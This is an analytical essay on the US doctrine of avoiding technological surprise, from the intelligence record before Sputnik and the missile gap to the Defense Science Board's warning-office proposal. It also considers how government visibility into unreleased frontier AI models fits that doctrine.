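# Avoiding technological surprise: the US doctrine from Sputnik to DARPA and its application to frontier AI

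## What technological surprise means

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The US government responded in February 1958 by creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later renamed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA still traces its origin to Sputnik and says its mission is to "create and prevent technological surprise" for national security.

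A technological surprise is a new capability, or a new use of an old one, for which decision makers are unprepared. But defense and intelligence specialists who met in 2009 to discuss the problem found that they had no standard definition of the term, according to the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2009). *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a later National Academies report written for the Army, starts from a psychological account of surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. Their expectations come largely from the habits and assumptions of the organization they work in. On this view, surprise depends as much on the observer as on the technology, so the same event can surprise a cabinet but not specialists.

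Knowing about a technology does not protect a country from it. In the Second World War, German engineers understood that metallic chaff dropped from aircraft would confuse radar, and they had tested such a weapon. Germany ended the program because it feared the British would find out about it. The British developed their own version and used it against German radar. Michael Handel, a scholar of naval strategy whom the National Academies committee quotes, thought Germany lost the defensive air battle over its own territory because of this "ostrich-like" policy.

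### When a surprise is strategic

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) for Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates "core planning assumptions," alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. It offers four criteria, drawn from historical cases of strategic surprise in general.

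One is who causes the surprise. If a rival state acquires a capability that shifts the balance of power, the surprise can be strategic even if the United States had that capability first. Their examples of perpetrators are Japan at Pearl Harbor, the Soviet Union with Sputnik, al-Qaeda, Hamas, and China with the AI model DeepSeek R1. All are foreign, and they write that in most cases the perpetrator meant to catch its target unaware.

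A technological surprise must also surprise a decision maker who shapes overall policy in the area, so a shock felt only by engineers does not count. Decision makers can be surprised even after a warning, if it came too early, seemed improbable or did not fit the agenda. The disruption must be deep in at least one domain. Weapons of mass destruction are the clearest case, because their existence alone forces rivals to redo their plans and alliances.

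The remaining criterion, the response, is ambiguous. A surprise is strategic if it warrants a major response, but Langan Riekhof and Lin add that policymakers' reactions help determine whether it counts, which makes the label "somewhat discretionary." A government can fail to respond to a strategic surprise if the test is the response a development warrants, but not if the test is the response it gets. The first test is more useful for judging officials, though the second probably explains part of Sputnik's reputation, since much of what people remember about it is what Washington did next.

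The framework's criterion about perpetrators is looser for technology, because some technologies may be so transformative that the actors matter less than the impact, and some disruptions need no human intention at all. Otherwise, the framework would barely apply to an American company that builds something alarming without intending harm.

### Where surprise enters

Langan Riekhof and Lin then follow a technology through its life and ask where it can surprise.

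Some technological surprises come from new science. The discovery of prions in 1982 contradicted the prevailing view that an infectious agent needs DNA or RNA, and eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. Such surprises are rare and hard to recognize, because early reports of a real breakthrough look much like error or hype. More often, people know a technology is possible but misjudge when it will arrive, or know a device but miss one of its uses. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before US intelligence expected it. Soldiers in Ukraine now use hobby quadcopters, sold for aerial photography, to spot for artillery and drop grenades.

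How fast a technology spreads can also be a surprise. It took almost 70 years after Edison's light bulb for most American households to have electric light, while smartphones and large language models spread within a few years. Later effects can take even longer to appear, as with asbestos, a useful industrial material that turned out to cause cancer. Some of these effects depend on other inventions, just as the internet needed personal computers and smartphones before it could reach ordinary people.

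Langan Riekhof and Lin think the greatest risk now comes from unplanned uses and long-run effects. They think a new technology is less likely to emerge by surprise because research is so open. That may be true of most fields, but it is less true of AI, where the most capable models can stay inside a company for months before outsiders see them.

The Defense Warning Office, part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, has an older, more military scheme with four numbered types of surprise. The National Academies committee adopted it in 2026 and supplied the examples below. The last column gives the nearest stage in Langan Riekhof and Lin for each type.

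| Type | What surprises | Example | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major breakthrough in science or engineering | US stealth aircraft, which could evade Soviet radar | Emergence |
| 2 | The revelation of another party's secret progress | Britain's use of a machine called the Bombe to break Germany's Enigma cipher | None |
| 3 | Faster progress than anyone expected | British radar in the Battle of Britain, with greater range and accuracy than Germany's | Timing |
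| 4 | A new application of available means | German panzer divisions in the invasion of France in 1940 | Application |

The types overlap. Stealth is the main example of a breakthrough here, but it was also secret progress because the program was highly classified. It was based on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, so the underlying idea came from the side it surprised.

Secret progress has no counterpart among the life stages because it concerns who knows about a technology, not how mature the technology is. In the 2009 example, the United States learned at the end of the Cold War that the Soviet Union had never stopped producing biological agents, although it had pledged to stop more than 21 years earlier. A second symposium met in 2010, and the resulting volume of the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* listed breakthroughs, new uses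 and unexpectedly rapid progress, but not secret progress. Yet secret progress is the closest fit of the four types for an AI model that a company has finished but not announced.

A surprise may also go unnoticed for a long time. Britain, for example, did not declassify the Bombe, its wartime codebreaking machine, until the mid-1970s. Participants in the 2009 symposium listed four points at which a target might recognize a surprise: when someone develops the technology, when an adversary decides on a hostile act, when the adversary uses the technology, and when the target discovers that use. The time between use and discovery determines what response is still possible, and National Academies participants thought it was growing, above all in cyberspace.

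### Strategic and tactical warning

Handel argued in 1987 that good intelligence work could prevent technological surprise, even though surprise attacks had almost never been prevented. The National Academies committee concluded in 2026 that governments can reduce the risk but not remove it. Analysts face more pieces of information than they can connect, and large organizations prefer to be predictable, which makes them easy to surprise.

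If some surprises are inevitable, warning can still aim to limit the damage, which is how Davis (2003) defined its purpose in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center. He distinguished two kinds of warning. Tactical warning is about when, where and how a specific incident will happen, such as an attack or what he called a "menacing weapons breakthrough" by an adversary. Strategic warning comes well before signs of any particular incident. It alerts officials to a change in the level or character of a danger, so that they can decide which of many plausible threats deserve money and attention.

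Davis compared the government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come. The homeowner can still install lights, better locks and an alarm, but must pay for them without knowing whether anyone will ever break in. Davis also cited scholars who argue that a government that is prepared but has no specific warning will limit the damage better than one that is warned but unprepared.

Specialists do not use "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" consistently. Proctor (2024), who would drop both terms, found in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the National Intelligence University, that the distinction dominates the literature but its meaning varies from author to author. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the classic American handbook on the subject, defined strategic warning as a judgment that the enemy had decided, or probably had decided, to use force. Others define it by a time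 horizon, such as six months to two years, or by the rank of the official who receives it.

His complaint applies most strongly to military attack, where the definitions were developed with Soviet bombers and missiles in mind. The distinction is still useful for technology. Strategic warning means knowing that a development is coming, but not its exact date or form. Tactical warning includes those details. In 2025, an official who expected AI models to become expert at finding software flaws had strategic warning. For tactical warning, the official would also have needed to know that a particular company had trained such a model, how good it was, and when other people would get it.

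### Frontier models and what a government can see

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so the term is hard to define in law. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several attempts. One of them, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and to perform well at tasks that threaten security or public health. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), drops the size requirement. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency designates a model as a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a threshold on a classified test, so a model that led the world in biology but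 was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained, and often uses internally, but has not offered to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, and notes that such systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Staff may use versions that comply with any request, or let a model edit the company's code and launch training runs. Only some of these models are later released to the public. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

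In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer to define internal deployment by the work a model does, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, so that the definition includes public models used for sensitive internal work. That suits a safety regulator, but a narrower definition that excludes public models is better for studying surprise, because surprise starts with a capability that officials cannot buy or try for themselves. One example is Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model behind much of the policy argument of 2026, which the company's staff used widely in the later stages of its development.

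Visibility means what a government can learn about a model, by report, test or direct access, before the public can use it. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Before then, according to Kwon and Casper, information comes only from the company, and mostly when the company chooses, so regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

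The three routes to visibility give officials different knowledge. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but not the evaluation data behind them, so officials learn only what the developer has concluded. Testing lets officials check those conclusions, at least on the tasks the testers thought to include. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing, and by May 2026 it had agreements with five large developers, as Bailey (2026) reports in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*. Direct access lets officials look for uses that no one thought to test. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can volunteer to provide this access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners.

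### The doctrine's four working parts

American practice since Sputnik comes down to four jobs: get warning, act on it, build first, and compare capabilities.

Intelligence analysts are mainly responsible for warning. They look for signs of foreign technical progress and tell officials what is coming. Different people are responsible for acting on the warning. In Davis's reading of the public record, intelligence agencies gave strategic warning before September 11, 2001, and officials believed it, but the government did not take protective measures that matched the warning.

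Building first means that an American laboratory should develop a surprising capability before a rival has it. Handel drew the same lesson from the chaff affair. Science is open to both sides, he argued, so it is safer to assume the enemy knows as much as you do and stay a step ahead than to hold back research for fear of giving ideas away.

Net technical assessment is a structured comparison of countries' standing in one technology and of what each could do with it. A list of which countries have the technology would miss important differences. Britain and Germany both had radar in 1940, but Britain had the advantage because its sets were better and the Royal Air Force used them to get the most out of a limited number of aircraft.

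All four jobs developed around a foreign rival. Spies and satellites collect intelligence on other countries, the government paid for much of the leading work in fields where it wanted to be first, and the comparisons are between nations. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology and DARPA research produced the early internet, but private companies have dominated AI since the rise of deep learning, as Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) observe in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Private development was already a problem for warning in 2009, when symposium participants complained that companies generally did not tell analysts about potentially threatening technology. By May 2026 Bailey was describing an administration "caught flat-footed" by a model from an American firm.

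The doctrine of avoiding technological surprise was made for a rival state's secrets, and it is unclear whether it suits a capability held by an American company. Unlike the Soviet Union, the company is subject to US law, may be willing to talk, and may have offices a short drive from the people who most need to know about its model.

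## What the US government knew before Sputnik

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month program of research in the earth sciences that began in July 1957. The Soviet government announced the same plan shortly afterward. According to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*, both programs were well known, but many Americans never imagined that the Soviets would be first.

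In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley (2017) use declassified files to show that President Eisenhower and his advisers had followed the Soviet program for years before Sputnik. They reject the popular account that the launch caught Washington off guard because the CIA gave no warning, and they blame policy rather than intelligence for what happened. They are hardly neutral, since Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley belonged to the agency's history staff (Code and Dagger, *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017), but many of the documents are now public and can be checked.

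### A panel on surprise attack

American satellite policy grew out of a larger worry that the Soviet Union, if it could put its atomic bombs on long-range rockets, might attack with almost no notice. On March 27, 1954, Eisenhower met an obscure scientific advisory committee to discuss what science could do for national security, according to *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*. The meeting led to the Technological Capabilities Panel, which he authorized that July.

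James Killian, the president of MIT, recruited 42 engineers and scientists for the panel. Between September 1954 and February 1955 they held 307 meetings with defense and intelligence organizations, and they could see every plan and project they asked about, according to MIT's aerospace department. Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, led the intelligence group, which called its part of the report "Intelligence: Our First Defense Against Surprise."

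The panel's main request, in a passage that the Air Force Historical Foundation reprints, was that the government give the highest national priority to the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The panel also recommended an immediate program to build a very small satellite, and a new look at "freedom of space," the question of whether a satellite may pass over other countries without their permission. Eisenhower later followed the same order, putting missiles well ahead of satellites.

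### Three years of estimates

The first warning came on September 24, 1954, before the panel had finished. Richard Bissell, a special assistant to the CIA's director, wrote that a small satellite was "almost certainly feasible" within three years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik three years and ten days later. Bissell also wrote that the two countries were about equally capable of launching a satellite, and he wanted the United States to do it first for the prestige.

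The agencies first jointly forecast a Soviet satellite in December 1955, in the CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs*. It was a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment by the civilian and military intelligence services. The analysts thought the Soviets were trying to build a satellite as soon as they could, mainly for its psychological effect. They expected a simple one by 1958 and one that could collect and transmit scientific data by 1963. Their evidence was thin, consisting of a new commission on space travel at the Soviet Academy of Sciences and public remarks by officials and scientists.

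Spies could not have given the US much better warning by stealing a launch date, because the Soviet government did not approve its first satellite project until January 30, 1956. A synopsis published by Nebraska Studies shows that Sergei Korolev, the project's chief designer, signed a plan later that year to launch a heavy scientific satellite in 1957. The Soviets eventually launched a much simpler sphere instead.

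Also in January 1956, the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence told the Pentagon that the Soviets could launch a satellite earlier, in late 1956 or early 1957, if they cared enough about being first and spared no cost or effort. By October the office had dropped the 1956 date but still thought a small satellite was possible in early 1957.

Soviet scientists talked freely about their satellite program, but what they said did not always help US intelligence. In April 1956 the CIA heard that Leonid Sedov, whom it believed to be the program's lead scientist, had said the satellite might not be ready during the International Geophysical Year. Agency staff could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax.

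In March 1957, the agencies approved the next National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*. They expected the Soviets to make a major effort to launch the first satellite and judged that they could orbit one with some scientific value that year. Fifteen months earlier, the agencies had given 1963 as the date for such a satellite.

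In April, analysts received new information that the Soviets were preparing to launch either an ICBM or a satellite. The two possibilities were closely related because the Soviets had combined their missile and satellite programs. U-2 spy planes had also photographed a second missile site, at Tyuratam in Central Asia. According to Ryan and Keeley, CIA director Allen Dulles added the photographs to his May 10 briefing for Eisenhower at the last minute. The published minutes of that day's National Security Council meeting omit part of what Dulles said about the Soviet program, so they cannot be used to confirm this.

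Over the summer the hints became more specific. One Soviet scientist told the press that the launch would come in the next few months. Another told a colleague that it would be in September or October, and a CIA report recorded the remark on July 17. But Dulles had written to the Pentagon on July 5 that the evidence did not justify assigning even a probability to any launch date. On September 30 the CIA reported from a conference in Washington that a Soviet delegate had said the satellite was still being tested. The Soviets launched it on October 4, the last day of the conference.

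Officials had good strategic warning by the end of 1955, almost two years before Sputnik. They had only fragments of tactical warning, and the last of these was misleading.

### Why the United States chose the slower rocket

The National Security Council, the president's senior committee on foreign and defense policy, took up satellites in May 1955. Its policy paper, NSC 5520, proposed a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds, for about $20 million, using parts from existing rockets. The paper is attached to the council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957).

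US officials wrote that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits," and that a Soviet success might weaken other countries' resolve against Communist threats because the link between satellites and ICBMs would be unmistakable. Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, added a letter calling the project a race that the United States must not lose.

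The same paper's instructions were much less urgent. The Pentagon was to be able to launch a satellite by 1958, provided this did not materially delay other major defense programs. The launch should have international sponsorship to stress its peaceful purpose. The United States should do nothing to suggest that it needed consent from the countries the satellite passed over.

This last condition mattered because Eisenhower wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union. If a harmless scientific satellite passed over other countries and nobody objected, a reconnaissance satellite could follow under the same principle. Launching the scientific satellite on a military rocket would have made it look less harmless. It might also have exposed missile technology to the Soviets and taken engineers away from the ICBM.

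In the fall of 1955 the administration chose between proposals from the armed services. The Army offered to use its existing Redstone rocket. The Naval Research Laboratory offered Vanguard, an unclassified project that would carry better instruments, but two stages of its rocket were still in development. Vanguard could not be ready before 1958, a year after the Army's version. Ryan and Keeley point out that Vanguard's separation from military work was partly for show, since military laboratories did all the country's rocket research.

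By April 1957 the estimated cost of Vanguard, the satellite program, had risen from $15–20 million to $110 million. The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for May 10 show Eisenhower complaining that engineers had begun to "gold-plate" the satellite before anyone had proved they could put one into orbit. He told the council that prestige depended on reaching orbit, not on the instruments. At the same meeting Dulles warned that if the Soviets succeeded and the United States did not even try, Moscow would gain a propaganda weapon.

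Five months before Sputnik, the president understood the argument about prestige and had heard it again from his intelligence chief. He decided that the United States could not back out of the program, but the minutes don't record anyone proposing to speed it up. He ordered that it continue without becoming more elaborate, capped its cost at $110 million, and asked the scientists to look for savings.

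### Who was surprised

The launch did not alarm Eisenhower. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, later remembered him saying that he had already been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more. On October 10 Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) that the launch had not come as a surprise. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the Soviets had helped the United States by establishing freedom of space, since Sputnik had passed over practically every country on earth without a protest. On October 8 he had told Eisenhower that the Soviets had done the United States "a good turn, unintentionally," according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*. The president then asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

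*The President's News Conference* of October 9 (Eisenhower, 1957) opened with a reporter asking what the president was going to do about the Soviet satellite and the ICBM that the Soviets said they had tested in August. Eisenhower replied that the two were related only indirectly, which fairly described the American program but not the Soviet one. Quarles told the council the next day that the Soviets had always run their satellite work as part of their military missile program. People who took Sputnik as news about missiles had understood its main significance, even if they exaggerated how far behind the United States was.

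Most of Congress was surprised too. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, recalled the "profound shock" of realizing that another nation might overtake the United States in technology. When Eisenhower promised that the American satellite would be better, Johnson suggested it might have chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers. Representative William Minshall of Ohio accused the CIA of being asleep at the switch.

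He had probably never heard the CIA's forecasts. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the CIA had kept senior members fully informed. But when the agency reviewed its records in January 1958, it found eight briefings on Soviet missiles to two committees over the previous two years, with no mention of the satellite estimate. An unrecorded session may have covered it, but even then the warning reached only a few members.

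According to NASA, the administration had expected the launch but not the amount of public concern. Bissell, Rockefeller and Dulles had all warned Eisenhower about the politics. Sputnik is an awkward case for Langan Riekhof and Lin, who list it as a strategic surprise but require that such an event surprise a decision maker who shapes policy, because Eisenhower was surprised only by the political reaction to the satellite.

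### How well the CIA's account holds up

The public documents support Ryan and Keeley's main claim, that the government had strategic warning, but give less support to some of their stronger wording. Ryan and Keeley open by saying that officials knew a Soviet satellite would probably be in orbit by the end of 1957. The March estimate was more cautious. It said that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 and would probably try hard to be first, but it did not predict a launch that year. CIA reviewers drew the same distinction in 1958, writing that the agency had been very proud when events seemed to prove the estimate right, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite."

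Estimates of when a launch would be possible also varied, with officials at different times giving late 1956, early 1957, some point in 1957, and by 1958. After the launch, Dulles told the council that the agencies had expected the Soviets to be capable of it any time after November 1957, which was a month too late. Because there were so many estimates, it is less impressive that one of them was right. The CIA now states on its website that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. But Ryan and Keeley describe the June article as hedged, and Dulles's letter of July 5 suggests he did not think a launch was imminent.

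The most damaging evidence comes from an interview that Ryan and Keeley themselves quote. Eloise Page, who worked in a CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, recalled that by May 1957 her unit knew the launch angle and that the launch would take place between September 20 and October 4. She said she urged Colonel Jack White, the head of the missile division in the scientific office, to tell policymakers, but he refused because the information came from the Soviets and he did not believe anything they said publicly.

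Page may remember the story as better than it was. The earliest document Ryan and Keeley found with a similar date is the July report. But even if the warning came only in July, the CIA had something close to tactical warning for more than two months. If Page is right about White, one skeptical official kept that warning from going further. That looks like a small intelligence failure, which is hard to reconcile with Ryan and Keeley's conclusion that there was none.

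The agencies did worse on the rocket than on the satellite. In March 1957 they thought the Soviet Union was probably developing an ICBM, but they had no direct evidence. The Soviets flew one on August 21. When a congressional subcommittee asked about it, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny that the test had succeeded. Quarles admitted to the council in October that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the government had believed. Not knowing the state of Soviet rocketry did more lasting harm than not knowing the satellite's launch date, because it made the later fear of a "missile gap" possible.

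Herbert Scoville, a senior CIA scientist, was harder on the agency than Ryan and Keeley are. He told trainees in 1961 that "we guessed right, but still did not succeed," because the analysts had too few facts to persuade anyone to act. Historians have put more blame on the White House. Karl Weber, who wrote the CIA's 1972 history of its scientific office, thought the administration had judged the proposed satellites as research tools and ignored their value in psychological warfare. Yanek Mieczkowski concluded that the administration "rated science higher than speed." These criticisms are compatible, because the analysts did lack facts, but better facts would not have removed the president's reasons for not hurrying.

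### What a launch date would have changed

If Page's window had reached Eisenhower in July 1957, it would have been too late to win the race with Vanguard, whose first complete three-stage test rocket did not leave for Florida until October 9. An Army rocket put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on January 31, 1958. To beat the Soviets, the administration would probably have had to choose the Army in 1955 or 1956. By then it already had the warnings that mattered for that choice, and it chose Vanguard anyway. Ryan and Keeley also doubt that more detailed reporting would have changed Eisenhower's mind, given his views on a space race and his wish to protect military secrets.

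With a launch date, Eisenhower could have told Americans to expect a Soviet satellite in the fall, which would have removed some of the shock. To address their fears that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, he would also have had to reveal secret evidence. U-2 photographs had persuaded him that the Soviets were not far ahead, and in November 1957 Dulles advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower decided against it, and the public went on judging the balance of power by the only evidence it had, the satellite in orbit.

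## Why warnings fail and false alarms occur

The warnings about Sputnik reached the president, who decided not to hurry. Many warnings do not get that far. A warning can fail because no one notices a sign of the danger, an analyst misreads it, a decision maker doesn't believe the analyst, or an organization neither spends money nor changes its habits. Efforts to catch every danger also produce false alarms, which make the next warning harder to believe.

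### From signal to action

The classic account of the early stages is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Wohlstetter examined the information American officials had before the Japanese attack of December 1941, including decoded diplomatic messages. She called a clue that points to the real danger a "signal" and the irrelevant or misleading material around it "noise". Washington had plenty of signals. They look obvious in hindsight, but at the time they competed with signs that Japan would strike in Southeast Asia or Siberia.

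Much of the noise around a new technology is ordinary research. Scientists published more than 600,000 papers in 2003, according to an estimate cited by the Defense Science Board (2009), a committee of outside experts that advised the secretary of defense. An adversary can also add noise deliberately. Russia, for example, disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises.

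Analysts may see a signal and still misread it, because they interpret it through what they already believe. In an example from Langan Riekhof and Lin, American analysts detected a Communist buildup in Vietnam before the 1968 Tet Offensive but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. Analysts may also assume that a rival will reason as they would. Even a correct reading has to reach the right office. Before September 11, 2001, legal and cultural barriers slowed the exchange of information between intelligence agencies and the police.

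The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) that the victim's intelligence services usually notice something before a sudden attack, and that the attack succeeds mostly because leaders doubt the warning or wait too long to act on it. Leaders wait because mobilizing an army is expensive and can provoke the war it is meant to prevent, and because the evidence usually improves with time.

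After a false alarm, leaders are more tempted to wait the next time. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its military readiness because it feared an Egyptian attack, but none came. That October, its leaders put off full mobilization until the morning of the day Egypt and Syria attacked. Handel pointed out that a correct warning can look like a false alarm afterward. If a country mobilizes and its enemy then calls off the attack, nobody can be sure the enemy meant to carry it out.

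Officials may also believe a warning and do little about it. Governments had many warnings of a global pandemic before COVID-19, but a pandemic seemed unlikely in any given year and decision makers had more immediate problems.

### The Defense Science Board's diagnosis

In the summer of 2008, the Defense Science Board studied what it called capability surprise, and its main report, published in September 2009, divided surprises into two categories. "Known" surprises are dangers that the country should have seen coming but did not prepare for. The Board named attacks on computer networks, attacks on satellites, and nuclear weapons as three known surprises of its time. "Surprising" surprises are those that someone might have foreseen but that were hidden among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities, too many for the country to pursue.

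The Board concluded that the biggest problem in both categories was failing to decide which possibilities to act on and how far to go. Failing to foresee them mattered less. Its example of delay is President Roosevelt's response to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By the Board's account, Roosevelt funded a study at $6,000 a year and took two more years to start a serious program.

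Officials had understandable reasons for neglecting the known surprises. Addressing them was expensive, and nobody could say how much protection would be enough. The military disliked exposing its own weaknesses. The Board also thought the United States had not yet "been hurt badly enough."

The Board's historical evidence fits its diagnosis less neatly than it suggests. The Board listed 18 surprises, from Pearl Harbor to a Chinese anti-satellite test, with a short explanation of each. It wrote that the reason was rarely that "we didn't imagine it," but for nine of the 18 it gave a lack of imagination as at least part of the cause. Perhaps it meant that somebody had imagined these events but the people in charge had not. In that case, those people needed persuading as much as they needed a better way to sort threats. The Board's explanation for Sputnik, that Americans thought it was years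 away, is wrong about the government, which had expected a Soviet satellite by about 1958.

A larger weakness is that all 18 cases are surprises and none are false alarms, although the Board had famous false alarms to choose from. Investigators who look back at a disaster will almost always find someone who predicted it, because someone in a large government will have predicted almost any event. To judge whether officials should have listened, investigators would also need to count the similar warnings that turned out to be wrong.

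### The warning office

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to set up a Capability Assessment, Warning, and Response Office. Its staff would scan widely for possible threats and choose the few most worrying. They would then use analysis or build prototypes to work out what an adversary could really do with each, and compare that with American defenses. Where the defenses fell short, the office would give the secretary of defense options with rough costs and a recommendation.

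This design addressed the gap between warning and action. The office would have one deputy from the intelligence community and another from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so that the people who found a threat would work beside people who could propose a response. The Board also asked for a protected budget. It expected much of the Pentagon to feel duty-bound to push the office aside, since the office would report bad news about other people's programs.

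The Pentagon appears never to have created the warning office that all three of the study's panels recommended. Its policy staff answered the study's second volume in a short memo, Hicks's *Final Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force 2008 Summer Study* (2010). They agreed with the Board in general terms and cited the new Cyber Command and work on fielding equipment faster, but did not mention the office.

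Parts of the idea appeared elsewhere. In 2012, the Pentagon set up a Strategic Capabilities Office to analyze emerging threats and demonstrate disruptive technologies, and shifted $60 million to support it. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), a study for the Navy, judged that this covered some of the early steps in managing surprise. It still called for a separate naval office, even though the Navy had recently closed one with a related job because it lacked the money, staff and authority to be effective. According to the Department of War's *Direct Report Offices*, the secretary of defense now has a red team, a group that thinks through an adversary's likely moves. The 2009 study had asked for something similar.

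In 2018 the Defense Science Board was still doing the scanning itself, in occasional studies. It called that year's study a "quick look" at what the Pentagon might regret neglecting by 2028 and picked ten areas, including the electrical grid and defense against autonomous systems (Defense Science Board, 2019). Outside advisers can draw up such a list, but they cannot follow each threat from month to month or make anyone choose a response. The Pentagon has since merged the Board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

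### When a warning is worth acting on

Even a good warning system will raise mostly false alarms if the dangers it looks for are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts examine 1,000 possible threats, of which 20 are real. They flag 90% of the real threats, but also 10% of the others. The result is 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
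| Real threats | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not real | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 warnings, 18 are right, so any one warning has about a 15.5% chance of being right. An official who has seen five of these warnings fail may conclude that the analysts are incompetent, even though those failures are consistent with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

If the analysts caught all 20 real threats, the share of warnings that were right would rise only from 15.5% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8% instead would raise that share to half. A second warning from an independent source with the same accuracy would raise the chance that a threat is real from 15.5% to about 62%. But two reports are often less independent than they look, since both may come from the same defector or the same speech.

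A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. The test is whether

probability × loss × share of the loss avoided > cost of acting.

Suppose that a threat would cause $10 billion of damage and that preparing for it would avoid 40% of that. At a probability of 15.5%, preparation saves an expected $620 million, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Without the warning, the probability is 2% and the expected saving is only $80 million. Preparation that costs $100 million per threat is therefore worthwhile for each of the 116 threats that the analysts flagged, but not for all 1,000 possible threats.

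The price of responding to warnings matters as much as their accuracy. If officials spent $100 million on each of the 116 warnings, they would pay $11.6 billion and avoid $72 billion in losses. At $1 billion each, they would pay $116 billion to avoid the same losses. It therefore makes sense to begin with cheap steps, such as a closer look or a rehearsal, and to save expensive ones for warnings that still seem credible afterward. A late warning also reduces the share of the loss avoided, because that share depends on the preparation margin, which is the warning time minus the time that preparation takes.

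The probability of a threat that has never occurred and the full downsides of responding to it are the hardest things to estimate. A response costs money, but a rival may also react to the preparations, and officials who acted on a false alarm may ignore the next warning.

### The missile gap

The most expensive false alarm of the period grew out of Sputnik. In November 1957, a month after the launch, a committee of outside experts gave Eisenhower a secret report called *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, later known as the Gaither report after the committee's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The committee had begun with a question about fallout shelters but ended by warning that Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended about $44 billion in new spending over five years, when the annual defense budget was around $40 billion. Eisenhower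 turned down most of it, but the report's conclusions soon leaked to the press.

The intelligence agencies were also worried, and in August 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after fielding its first ones, and 500 by 1961 or 1962. As with the satellite, this was an estimate of what the Soviets could do if they tried hard enough, but in public debate it easily became a forecast of what they would do.

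American satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Later research has put the number at about four, and the missile gap was in favor of the United States. The early Soviet missile was so large and awkward that the Soviet Union built very few and waited for a better one.

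By then, the alarm had affected American politics. Lehman (2016) writes in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, an essay for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that fear of a missile gap was a central issue in the 1960 presidential election and may have helped decide it. The fear also made U-2 flights over Soviet missile fields more urgent. In 1960 the Soviets shot down one of the planes, and a planned summit on Berlin collapsed.

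The effect on arms spending is harder to isolate. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967, and Lehman traces what he calls the largest nuclear buildup in history partly to Sputnik and the Soviet space flights that followed. But the stockpile was already growing fast under Eisenhower, who doubted that there was a missile gap, and many of the weapons were meant for the battlefield and had little to do with ICBMs. Contracts and political promises that the supposed gap had helped to justify remained in place after satellite photographs disproved it, and the Kennedy administration still settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

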